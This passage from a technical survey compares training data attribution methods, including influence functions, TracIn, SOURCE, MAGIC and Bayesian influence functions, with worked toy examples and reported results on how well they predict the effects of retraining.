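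The two-cluster correction splits the group into two clusters of examples with similar gradients and chooses a separate factor for each. This can help when a few unusual examples matter as much as thousands of ordinary ones. In one group of 6,000 MNIST images, the smaller cluster contained three images. Across all 100 groups of that size, leaving out the smaller cluster's contribution lowered the median $R^2$ from 0.995 to 0.636.

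The spread of scores within a group helps predict the size of the error. At 1% removal, groups with more varied scores tended to have larger squared errors, with median Spearman correlations of 0.87 for the logistic regression, 0.70 for the perceptron and 0.53 for the ResNet. At 50% removal, all three correlations were below 0.15, so the spread is least useful for the largest groups.

These tests are easier than those of Koh and colleagues in one respect, because removing a random group leaves many similar examples behind. The damping was also fairly high for the two neural networks, at 0.1 and 0.3, which reduces the curvature error. Removing all of a network's examples of one topic could produce much larger errors than those in the table.

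*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions* provides more direct evidence about retraining. On six combinations of datasets and models, including perceptrons and a ResNet-9, its pairwise correction predicted the effect of retraining without a group of examples substantially better than the plain sum did. When used to select instruction-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, it did better than earlier influence-based and similarity-based methods on five of seven tasks. Selection by ordinary influence scores did worse than random selection in this setting. One likely reason is that ranking examples separately can fill the selection with near-duplicates, each of which looks useful on its own.

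## Accounting for the whole training run

The influence formula uses only the gradients and curvature at the final parameters. It has no term for the order in which the model saw its examples, the learning rate at each step, or the running averages that optimizers such as Adam keep. If the model fitted an example early in training, that example's gradient is close to zero by the end, so its influence score is also close to zero.

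A three-step example shows why the order of training data matters. A model with one parameter $\theta$, starting at 0, trains on the numbers 8, 2 and 8, one at a time. The loss is $(\theta-x)^2/2$ and the learning rate is 0.5, so each step moves $\theta$ halfway to the current number.

| Step | Example | $\theta$ after the step | Change in final $\theta$ if skipped | Influence formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
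| 1 | 8 | 4 | −1 | −0.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | +0.5 | +1.17 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.5 | −2.5 | −0.83 |

The influence formula gives both 8s the same score because it evaluates them at the same parameters. In the actual run, the last 8 has two and a half times the effect of the first, because each of the two later steps halves the first one's effect.

In real networks, examples seen later in training don't always have more influence. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) reports that examples from the warm-up phase keep a large influence until the end of training, while the influence of examples from the middle falls below that of later ones. The sign of an example's influence can also change during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) tracks how a "dog" example affects learning "cat". Leaving the example out did the most harm around step 3,000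 and helped the most around step 6,000.

### Differentiating through the updates

Unrolled differentiation treats the entire training run as one long function of the example weights and differentiates it. Suppose that the example $z$ has weight $1+\epsilon$ whenever it appears, so that $\epsilon=-1$ removes it. Let $\eta_t$ be the learning rate at step $t$, $b$ the batch size and $H_t$ the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. For plain gradient descent, differentiating one update gives

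$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\epsilon}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\frac{d\theta_t}{d\epsilon}-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where the last term appears only if the batch contains $z$. The last term is the push that the example gives the model at this step, and the first carries earlier pushes forward. In the three-step run, $I-\eta_tH_t$ is 0.5, so the first 8 moves $\theta$ by 4 and a quarter of that survives.

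This derivative uses the gradient that each example had when the model trained on it, so an example can get a score even if its gradient has since vanished. But even the exact derivative can be close to zero after many passes over an example that did affect the model. In the earlier two-parameter model, the second example had an influence score of zero, although it alone taught the model to output 1 on its input. If each pass over that example closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the output and 1, the unrolled derivative is 0.39 after 10 passes and 0.0003 after 100.

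Naively unrolling a training run requires keeping every intermediate set of parameters in memory, so some earlier work on large models unrolled only the last epoch.

### Five assumptions and fading predictions

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five assumptions behind influence methods:

- **The loss is convex.** They prove that an invertible Hessian is enough. Close to a stationary point of the original loss, the reweighted loss has exactly one stationary point, and the usual formula gives the rate at which it moves.
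- **The Hessian is safe to invert.** It usually isn't, and their ResNet's Hessian had an eigenvalue of about −5. They recommend Arnoldi iteration instead.
- **The path of training doesn't matter.** Retraining may not end at the stationary point that the formula describes, so a method has to follow the updates.
- **The effects of separate steps add up.** TracIn assumes this, but an early change also alters every later step.
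- **The final parameters respond linearly to a small change in weight.** They consider this the one serious limitation, because the original and reweighted runs drift apart over time.

They prove an exponential upper bound, in the sum of the learning rates, on the distance between the two runs. They also measure exponential growth in the language model BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

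A linear prediction fails when the deviation becomes large enough to change the gradients and curvature at later steps. Exponential growth alone doesn't make it fail. If every step multiplies a deviation by 1.01, it is about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps, but still exactly proportional to its original size.

Their second experiment directly tested whether influence scores predict changes in test loss. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they computed scores for 32 training examples on 16 test examples. They then continued training from that checkpoint once for each training example, subtracting a hundredth of its loss at every step and keeping the batch order and other randomness fixed. For BERT, the correlation between the scores and the changes in test loss was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation faded more slowly but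 was never high, peaking at about 0.3 for TracIn.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict only the effect of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and that it is a mistake to test them against retraining from scratch. The experiment supports this for scores computed once, at the starting checkpoint. It doesn't rule out that a method could predict the result of a long run by following the run as it trains.

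They also found that conjugate gradients produced scores with no predictive power, because that solver requires a positive-definite Hessian. Switching to the conjugate residual method, which has no such requirement, solved the problem.

Schioppa and colleagues think the remaining use for influence scores is correcting individual mistakes. They took up to 50 training examples that supported a wrong prediction, changed their labels to the query's correct label, and fine-tuned the model for at most 50 steps. On the film reviews, this corrected many more mistakes than relabelling random examples of the same class. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average. The method needs scores that are accurate for a few dozen steps, and the fading experiment suggests they can be. Because relabelling can also teach the model false labels, they checked how many of its other predictions changed.

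### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start by crediting each training example with the fall in the query's loss at every step where the model trains on that example. The credits of all the examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss over training.

Computing this exactly would require knowing the query during training and evaluating its loss at every step. The practical version works as follows:

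1. Save checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ during training.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradients of the training example and the query.
3. Take their dot product and multiply it by the learning rate $\eta_i$.
4. Add up the results:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(q,\theta_i)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_i).$$

A positive score means the example lowered the query's loss. Scoring $n$ training examples takes $O(npk)$ time for a model with $p$ parameters, according to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022).

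The credit an example receives can differ greatly from the effect of leaving it out. Take the value 6 as a query in the three-step run:

| Step | Example | Fall in the query's loss at that step | Rise in the final loss if skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2.5 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.375 | 4.375 |

The credits add up to 17.875, the total fall in loss from 18 to 0.125. The first 8 gets by far the most credit because the model had not yet learned anything. But if we skip it, the later steps make up most of the difference. Only the last step has the same value in both columns, because nothing follows it. TracIn replaces every factor $I-\eta_tH_t$ in the unrolled derivative with the identity, so it treats early contributions as if they lasted until the end.

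Tan and colleagues criticize TracIn for departing from leave-one-out retraining in this way. Garima and colleagues defend the difference because deleting one of several copies of an example changes almost nothing, while TracIn still credits each copy. The checkpoint version also gives identical examples the same score, so both 8s would score equally. The survey describes these equal scores as an advantage for estimating an example's average effect over random orders.

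The choice of checkpoints affects which examples rank highest. Garima and colleagues mislabelled a tenth of CIFAR-10 and ranked the images by self-influence. More mislabelled deer and frogs appeared near the top with an early checkpoint, and more trucks with a later one. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with step-by-step TracIn than the final checkpoint, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened.

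### SOURCE

TracIn drops the factors that carry a change through later training. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduced, approximates them instead:

1. Divide the run into a few segments and save checkpoints from them. The experiments used six checkpoints.
2. Within each segment, treat the average gradient of the example and the average curvature as constant. SOURCE uses EK-FAC for the curvature.
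3. Calculate how much the example pushes the parameters during each segment.
4. Carry that push through all the later segments, add up what remains, and take the dot product with the query's gradient.

Constant curvature turns the unrolled derivative into a geometric series. Suppose a segment has $K$ steps, a learning rate $\eta$, curvature $H$ and an example gradient $g$. Each example appears in a batch with probability $b/n$, so on average it contributes $\eta g/n$ per step. Ignoring random variation between batches, the total is

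$$-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(I-\eta H)^j g=-\frac1n\left[I-(I-\eta H)^K\right]H^{-1}g.$$

If the loss curves upward in every direction and the learning rate is small enough for training to be stable, $(I-\eta H)^K$ shrinks to zero as $K$ grows, leaving $-H^{-1}g/n$, the influence formula. So the influence formula describes a single segment with fixed curvature that is long enough for the model to converge.

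For shorter segments, the sum is the same one that LiSSA computes, with training steps in place of solver steps, so it acts like damping of about $1/(\eta K)$. The learning rate and the length of training set this damping, so the user doesn't have to choose it.

A second segment with curvature $H_2$, learning rate $\eta_2$ and $K_2$ steps multiplies the first segment's contribution by $(I-\eta_2H_2)^{K_2}$. Suppose a model trains on one dataset and then on a second for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. Along a direction where the second dataset has curvature 0.5, 0.7% of the first dataset's effect remains, compared with 90% where the curvature is 0.01. The influence formula doesn't capture this difference. When applied to the combined data, it assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets, although the model may have forgotten part of the first.

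Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on regression, image and text classification, and language modelling. It predicted the effect of retraining without groups of examples better than existing methods, especially for models that had not converged or had trained in several stages. Six checkpoints take far less storage than a whole run, but they can't capture fast changes in curvature within a segment. SOURCE also inherits EK-FAC's errors.

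### Replaying a run exactly

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the unrolled derivative without approximating the curvature. They use REPLAY, an algorithm that differentiates through training in reverse:

1. Train the model once, with the initialization, batch order and all other randomness fixed.
2. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final parameters.
3. Go back one step. Recover the parameters, the optimizer's running averages and the batch from that step, and calculate how changing each example's weight would have changed the update. Combined with the gradient from the step after, this gives the example's contribution to the query's loss.
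4. Convert the gradient into one with respect to the state before the step, and repeat until the start of training.
5. Add up each example's contributions.

For the query 6 in the three-step run, this predicts that skipping each of the three examples separately would change the loss by 0.5, −0.25 and 1.25. The actual changes are 1, −0.125 and 4.375. The predictions rank the examples correctly but get the sizes wrong, because even an exact derivative gives only a linear estimate of the effect of removal.

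The backward pass uses the states of the run in reverse order. Storing all of them takes too much memory, and restarting from the beginning for each one takes too much time. REPLAY stores a few states spread over the run and recomputes the rest as needed. For $T$ steps, it stores about $\log T$ states and takes about $T+T\log T$ training steps. For a run of 1,000 steps, with logarithms to base 2, that is about 10 states and 11,000 steps, compared with about 500,000 steps if training restarted for each state.

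The method works only if training is smooth in the example weights, meaning that a small change in a weight changes the derivative only slightly. Doubling a small extra weight should then roughly double its effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that no method that adds up scores can predict such a procedure well.

Small changes to training can often fix this. Adam divides each update by $\sqrt v$, where $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and the derivative of $\sqrt v$ is very large when $v$ is tiny. At $v=10^{-12}$ the derivative is 500,000, but adding $10^{-6}$ under the root reduces it to 500. Ilyas and Engstrom used similar constants for their language models. Another fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC can't attribute anything to the data from those steps.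 Both fixes change how the model is trained, so they can't be used to explain a model that already exists.

### Agreement with retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with EK-FAC and TRAK by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same randomness. They tested a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and the language model Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions using small adapters.

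| Comparison | MAGIC | EK-FAC and TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| LDS, ResNet-9, 1% removed | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| LDS, GPT-2, small removals | close to 1 | below 0.4 |
| LDS, Gemma-2B, 1% removed | 0.97 | no better than guessing |
| Time for one query, ResNet-9 | 15 minutes | 20 to 100 times as long |
| Cost as queries are added | rises in proportion | roughly constant |

MAGIC also predicted the size of the loss, while the other methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's accuracy fell as more data was removed, as expected for a linear approximation.

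Each query needs its own replay, which takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model. Based on the ResNet-9 figures, MAGIC loses its compute advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 queries.

These results conflict with the claim that influence methods can't predict the outcome of retraining from scratch. The predictions in the fading experiment came from a single checkpoint, while MAGIC follows every update of a run chosen to be smooth. But the tests were also favourable because the ResNet-9 trained for only 600 steps and both language models started from pretrained parameters. No test therefore covered a language model's whole training run.

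### One run or the average run

EK-FAC and TRAK also had a different target from MAGIC. Retraining usually changes the random seed as well as the data, so a method can at best predict the average result. If $f$ is the query's loss after retraining and $\hat f$ is the prediction, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb E[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

No attribution method can reduce the variance, because it comes from the seed, not the data. Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate it by fixing all the randomness. To remove an example, they set its weight to zero and leave everything else in its batch unchanged. MAGIC therefore predicts how removing examples would have changed one particular model.

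Suppose that removing an example raises the query's loss by 0.3 with one seed and lowers it by 0.1 with another, so the average effect is a rise of 0.1. For the first run, MAGIC should predict a rise of 0.3, which has the wrong sign for the second. A developer investigating the model from the first run wants that prediction, while someone choosing data for the next training run wants the average. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging accurate predictions for several runs would give the average effect, but the effects for individual runs can't be recovered from the average.

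So part of the difference in LDS comes from the target, which favours MAGIC. The target probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since EK-FAC's LDS was just as low in the ResNet-9 test by Wang and colleagues, which averaged over seeds but removed half of the data.

We may learn very little about other runs from the scores for a single run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) used MAGIC to score blocks of 512 tokens in models that were learning arithmetic. When the seed, batch size or optimizer changed, the rank correlation between the old and new scores of the same blocks was between −0.01 and 0.09.

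Broader patterns did carry over. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts appeared at 2.1 to 2.6 times their expected rate among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Lee and colleagues also deleted each type of data and continued training, because a large share of the extreme scores doesn't by itself mean that a type helps overall. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Without the simple facts, it solved 126.

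### Long runs and the wrong optimizer

Lee and colleagues also tried to apply MAGIC to the full training run of a model with 86 million parameters. The gradient that REPLAY carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over the run's 30,518 steps, even 0.4% growth compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, far beyond the limit of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the size of the gradient removed the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.17 and 0.22 for two seeds. With 12 retrained models per seed, neither could be distinguished from chance.

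Short stretches of the same kind of training gave much better results. For a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues attributed four stretches of 100 steps, and the median LDS was at least 0.86 in each. A dot product of gradients from a single checkpoint had an LDS near zero on the same tests. For a model with 86 million parameters, however, a stretch of 400 steps gave an LDS of −0.08. Lee and colleagues also changed the batch size, so the length alone may not explain the low score.

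These results suggest that the limit Schioppa and colleagues described applies to ordinary long runs, even with an exact derivative. They also suggest a practical compromise of attributing short stretches of training and checking each by retraining. But this does not measure how data from one stretch affects a model thousands of steps later.

Many methods that don't replay the exact updates have an additional source of error because they assume plain stochastic gradient descent, while most modern models train with AdamW, a version of Adam. Removing an example from an AdamW run changes the optimizer's running averages, which change the size and direction of later updates. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived an unrolled formula that includes these averages. They compared it with the plain version by removing examples from single updates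 of AdamW runs and measuring the effect at the end of training. The table gives the Spearman correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they tested.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | $10^{-5}$ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
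| Convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-5}$ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, instructions | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, instructions | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimizer helped in every case, but the learning rate often mattered more. The largest relative improvement, 500%, was from 0.015 to 0.090, and 0.090 is still too low to be useful. Deng and colleagues found that most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation, which gets worse with larger steps and with more steps after the removal. Differences in floating-point rounding and hardware contributed little. A very small learning rate keeps the model close to where it started, so the high correlations in the table come from the easier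 cases.

The same trade-off affects data selection. Deng and colleagues chose training examples by predicting how much each would help after $K$ more steps. For a perceptron on MNIST, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$. In their four settings, looking a few steps ahead worked at least as well as attributing the whole run.

### Sharing replays between queries

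MAGIC's other limitation is that every query needs its own replay. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of replays by combining queries. Differentiation is linear, so a replay that starts from the sum of two queries' gradients returns the sum of their scores. If many queries depend on the training data in similar ways, a few well-chosen combinations may be enough to estimate all their scores.

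Their method SPELL chooses the combinations one at a time. It looks for directions that the earlier replays haven't covered and gives the queries roughly equal importance. Each replay also needs a forward pass through training to separate the queries again. For 500 queries with 1% of the data removed, the average LDS was:

| Model | 50 replays | 100 replays | 500 replays (exact MAGIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
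| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| GPT-2-style model, fine-tuned on short stories | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |

SPELL did better than both random combinations and using the same number of replays on individual queries, but with a tenth of the replays it retains only a little over a third of the LDS. That loss removes most of the advantage MAGIC had over EK-FAC and TRAK in the earlier ResNet-9 test, although the two tests used different queries and training settings.

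A second method, MAGE, minimizes the total error in the scores instead. With 100 replays on the ResNet-9, its relative error was 16%, but its LDS was 0.34, lower than SPELL's. Queries with large scores dominate the total error, while the LDS weights every query equally. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend different combinations for recovering the scores and for predicting the effects of removing data.

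## Averaging over random training runs

Training starts from random parameters and goes through the data in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. MAGIC holds this randomness fixed, but anyone choosing data for future runs needs to know the effect of removing an example averaged over many random runs. That average is hard to measure because the difference between two runs on the same data is often larger than the effect of removing one example.

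### How many retrainings one deletion needs

Suppose that the query's loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that deleting an example changes its average by $\delta$. If we train $R$ models with the example and $R$ without it, all with independent seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$. To make that half the size of the effect, we need

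$$R=\frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is 800 models of each kind. The effect of one example usually shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so if the variation between runs stays the same, a dataset ten times as large needs a hundred times as many runs.

Noise also limits how well a perfect method can do in a correlation test, as it may have done in the ImageNet tests by Basu and colleagues. Suppose the true average effects of different examples have a standard deviation of 0.01, again a tenth of the variation between runs. A method that predicts every average effect exactly would then have these Pearson correlations with the measured effects:

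| Retrainings per deleted example | Correlation of a perfect method |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.89 |

Using the same seeds with and without the example can reduce the number of runs needed. If the two losses for each seed have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their difference falls by a factor of ten, and 80 models with the example and 80 without are enough. But paired runs tend to diverge during training, which weakens the correlation.

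### Unstable scores and unstable references

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) examined five methods: influence functions, the dot product of gradients, the cosine of gradients, TracIn, and representer point selection, which uses features from the network's last layer. All five were unstable, influence functions extremely so and representer point selection less so. The leave-one-out effects that researchers use to judge such methods were just as unstable.

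An influence score can vary between runs and still be correct, because an example's true effect can vary too. It is a more serious problem that the leave-one-out results used as a reference are unstable, because a method can then fail the test even if its scores are accurate. K and Søgaard propose instead testing whether methods can detect poisoned training examples. This avoids the noisy reference, but like the search for mislabelled images, it doesn't test whether a score predicts the effect of retraining.

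Averaging scores over several runs makes them more stable, but an average doesn't show how much the effect varies. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, therefore treat an example's influence as a random variable with a mean and a variance. They used training sets of 150 MNIST images from three classes and 500 CIFAR-10 images, which were small enough to delete each example in turn. Pairing every training image with every test image gave 135,000 pairs for MNIST, with 900 test images, and 250,000 for CIFAR-10, with 500.

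For each deletion, they trained ten small convolutional networks with the image and ten without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. In one version the ten runs had different initializations, and in the other they shared an initialization but had different batch orders. They used a $t$-test to check whether each pair's average effect differed from zero. The table gives the average $p$-values, where a high value means that the effect can't be distinguished from noise.

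| Data | What varied | Leave-one-out | Influence functions | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Initialization | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| MNIST | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initialization | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

Initialization caused more noise than batch order. The cosine was the most stable score, but it isn't necessarily accurate, because a score can differ reliably from zero even when the effect of deletion does not.

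The absolute $p$-values are hard to interpret. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of 0.5, so an average of 0.692 suggests that the test is miscalibrated. The test treats all 2,500 pairings of 50 checkpoints with 50 others as independent observations, which makes $p$-values too low. It also counts differences between initializations as noise, although both sets of runs share the same initializations and many of those differences cancel out. This makes $p$-values too high, and it probably outweighs the first error on CIFAR-10.

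Nguyen and colleagues also found that the standard deviation of an effect was often larger than its average size. Pairs of training and test examples with a clear, consistent effect were rare but appeared in several experiments, and they recommend trusting influence scores only for such pairs. This advice is sensible for explaining one model's prediction but too strict for choosing training data, where a small average effect can matter even if it cannot be detected in any single run. Noise is also likely to hide more effects in practice, where training sets are far larger than in these experiments.

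### Attributing the distribution of trained models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) includes the variation between training runs in the attribution target. A dataset and a random training procedure determine a probability distribution over trained models. The goal is to predict how removing training data changes that distribution, or the resulting distribution of the model's output on a query.

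The size of a change then depends on how we compare two distributions. Suppose every run outputs 5 when a certain example is in the training set, but without it half the runs output 4 and half output 6. Removing the example leaves the mean unchanged, so its average influence is zero, but it raises the variance from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other, is 1.

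In a regression problem with one input, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing the example with the largest Wasserstein distance shifted the mean only modestly but made the model's predictions much more uncertain. A different example had the largest effect on the mean. On MNIST, they used influence functions to pick images whose removal would reduce the variance of an output without changing its mean much, and retraining without those images had the predicted effect.

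They also compared the rankings for 20 random subsets that each left out a tenth of the data, with 50 models trained on each. The top two subsets by change in mean and the top two by Wasserstein distance overlapped by 47% on a regression dataset about concrete and by 54% on MNIST. The top two by change in mean and by change in variance overlapped by 8% on concrete and 11% on MNIST, close to the 10% expected from unrelated rankings. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since a variance estimated from 50 models has a standard error of about 20%. The LDS, averaged over seeds, tests only predictions of the mean. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested predictions of the variance, every method except unrolled differentiation did poorly.

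They describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy rather than broken, and they tested this with a small network on the concrete data. For individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. For average outputs, it approached 0.9 as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds, even though the runs with and without each example had independent seeds. This is evidence that small average effects exist and are predictable, but it isn't a direct test of influence functions because the predictions came from unrolled differentiation.

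### Influence functions without convexity

The link to influence functions comes from following unrolled differentiation to the end of a very long run. Let $r$ be the derivative of the parameters with respect to extra weight on the example $z$. With small learning rates, the randomness of the batches averages out, and the parameters and their derivative approximately follow

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla J(\theta),\qquad \frac{dr}{dt}=-H(\theta)\,r-\nabla L(z,\theta),$$

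where $t$ is the sum of the learning rates so far. As the parameters settle at a minimum, the Hessian and the gradient of $z$ stop changing. The derivative then keeps moving until $Hr=-\nabla L(z,\theta)$. Along a direction where the curvature is 0.5 and the gradient is 1, for example, $r$ approaches −2. In general,

$$r\to-H^{+}\nabla L(z,\theta)+\text{a component along flat directions}.$$

The pseudoinverse $H^+$ inverts the curvature where it isn't zero and ignores flat directions. The first term is therefore the influence formula without damping.

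SOURCE leads to the same formula for a single long segment, but it assumes constant curvature. Here the curvature can change throughout training, and the loss can have many minima. Each run may end at a different one, and the formula then uses the gradient and Hessian at that minimum. The proof needs several conditions:

- The gradient of $z$ and the Hessian are bounded and change smoothly with the parameters.
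- The learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. A rate of $1/t$ at step $t$ satisfies this, and a constant rate doesn't.
- The run ends at a local minimum. At a saddle point, Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the derivative to grow without limit.
- At the minimum, the gradient of $z$ has no component along flat directions, where nothing would stop $r$ from growing.
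- The nonzero curvatures stay above some positive number.
- The parameters and $r$ stay bounded, and near a minimum the continuous version of training settles quickly enough.

These conditions are much weaker than convexity, but large models probably don't meet them. Their developers usually stop training before it converges, use Adam instead of plain gradient descent, and have no guarantee that the small curvatures stay away from zero.

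The theorem also concerns only an infinitesimal change in weight. The exact derivative and the influence formula can therefore agree and still both fail to predict the effect of deletion, as in the earlier two-parameter model.

If removing an example changes which minimum a run reaches, the influence formula misses that effect, because it describes only how each minimum moves. Suppose half of all runs end at a minimum with output 0 and half at one with output 1, and removing an example changes the split to 60% and 40% without moving either minimum. The average output falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but the formula predicts no change.

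Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the theorem by comparing the two kinds of prediction as a network trained on the concrete data. The correlation between them rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. The query's gradient had almost no component along flat directions, so the part the formula leaves out barely affected the predictions.

In the distributional reading, the formula approximates what retraining with less weight on the example would produce, so any damping beyond the curvature that weight decay adds is an error. The PBRF instead describes a small change to one finished model and includes damping in its definition. The distributional reading fits small networks trained to convergence, while the PBRF better describes the heavily damped scores that researchers compute for language models.

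The size of a predicted shift also matters more when the target is a distribution. EK-FAC can rank examples well but get the size wrong by a large factor. Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct the size without retraining. They multiply training gradients by the Hessian and then by EK-FAC's approximate inverse, and choose the single scaling factor that best recovers the original gradients. Without this scaling, EK-FAC's predicted distributions looked unreasonable.

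### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, also start from a distribution over models, but they choose one that makes the Hessian unnecessary. Suppose the probability of the parameters $\theta$ is proportional to $\exp\left(-\sum_i w_iL(z_i,\theta)\right)$, where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$. Differentiating the query's expected loss at $w_i=1$ gives

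$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\mathbb E\left[L(q,\theta)\right]=-\mathrm{Cov}\left(L(z_i,\theta),\,L(q,\theta)\right).$$

Giving a training example more weight makes parameters with a high loss on that example less probable. If the query's loss also tends to be high at those parameters, the expected query loss falls, so the example helps.

We can check this on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The distribution of $\theta$ is a normal curve with mean 4 and variance 1/4. For the training point 10 and the query 2, the covariance is −2.97, so extra weight on the 10 raises the query's expected loss at a rate of 2.97. The influence formula gives 3 in the same units, and the difference of 0.03 comes from the curvature of the two losses. By the covariance estimate, deleting the point should lower the loss by 2.97, which is still too much because the loss was only 2 at the fit. The covariance includes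 more of the loss's shape than the influence formula does, but it still gives only a linear estimate of the effect of deletion.

For a model with an invertible Hessian, the covariance approaches the classical influence score as the dataset grows, because the distribution becomes narrow and close to normal. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition, and sampling from the full distribution isn't feasible for them. Kreer and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the samples near the trained parameters $\tilde\theta$. They sample from the distribution proportional to

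$$\exp\left(-c\,J(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\tilde\theta\rVert^2\right),$$

where $c$ and $\gamma$ are constants that the user sets. If the distribution is close to normal and $\tilde\theta$ is a minimum, the result is approximately the damped influence formula, with damping of $\gamma/c$. The samples all come from around one model, so this local version doesn't average over training runs with different seeds.

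The sampling works as follows:

1. Start at the trained parameters.
2. Record the loss on every training example and query of interest.
3. Take a gradient step on a random batch, add a pull back towards $\tilde\theta$, and add random noise to every parameter.
4. Repeat for hundreds of steps, in several independent chains.
5. Compute the covariance between the recorded losses of each training example and each query.

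Replacing the covariance with a correlation keeps examples whose losses vary a lot from dominating the ranking. With 400 independent samples, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.05. The error is usually larger for successive steps of a chain, because they are not independent. This is precise enough to find strong relationships, but probably not to rank millions of weakly related sequences.

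### Cost and accuracy compared with EK-FAC

The method needs no curvature approximation and works for any differentiable network, including those with attention layers. The same samples can also be used to compute a correlation between each token in a training sequence and each token in a query. In Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, these correlations were high between words and their translations and between "3" and "three".

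The computation needed depends mainly on the number of training examples to score. With 2,000 samples, the Bayesian method needs 2,000 forward passes per example, so searching the 10 million sequences that Grosse and colleagues scanned would take 20 billion. Once fitted, EK-FAC needs only one gradient per sequence for a whole batch of queries. When Kreer and colleagues scored 400 training sequences against 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster on the largest models, but a larger search would spread EK-FAC's fitting time over more scores. In their image experiments, where fitting takes little time, EK-FAC was about five times faster.

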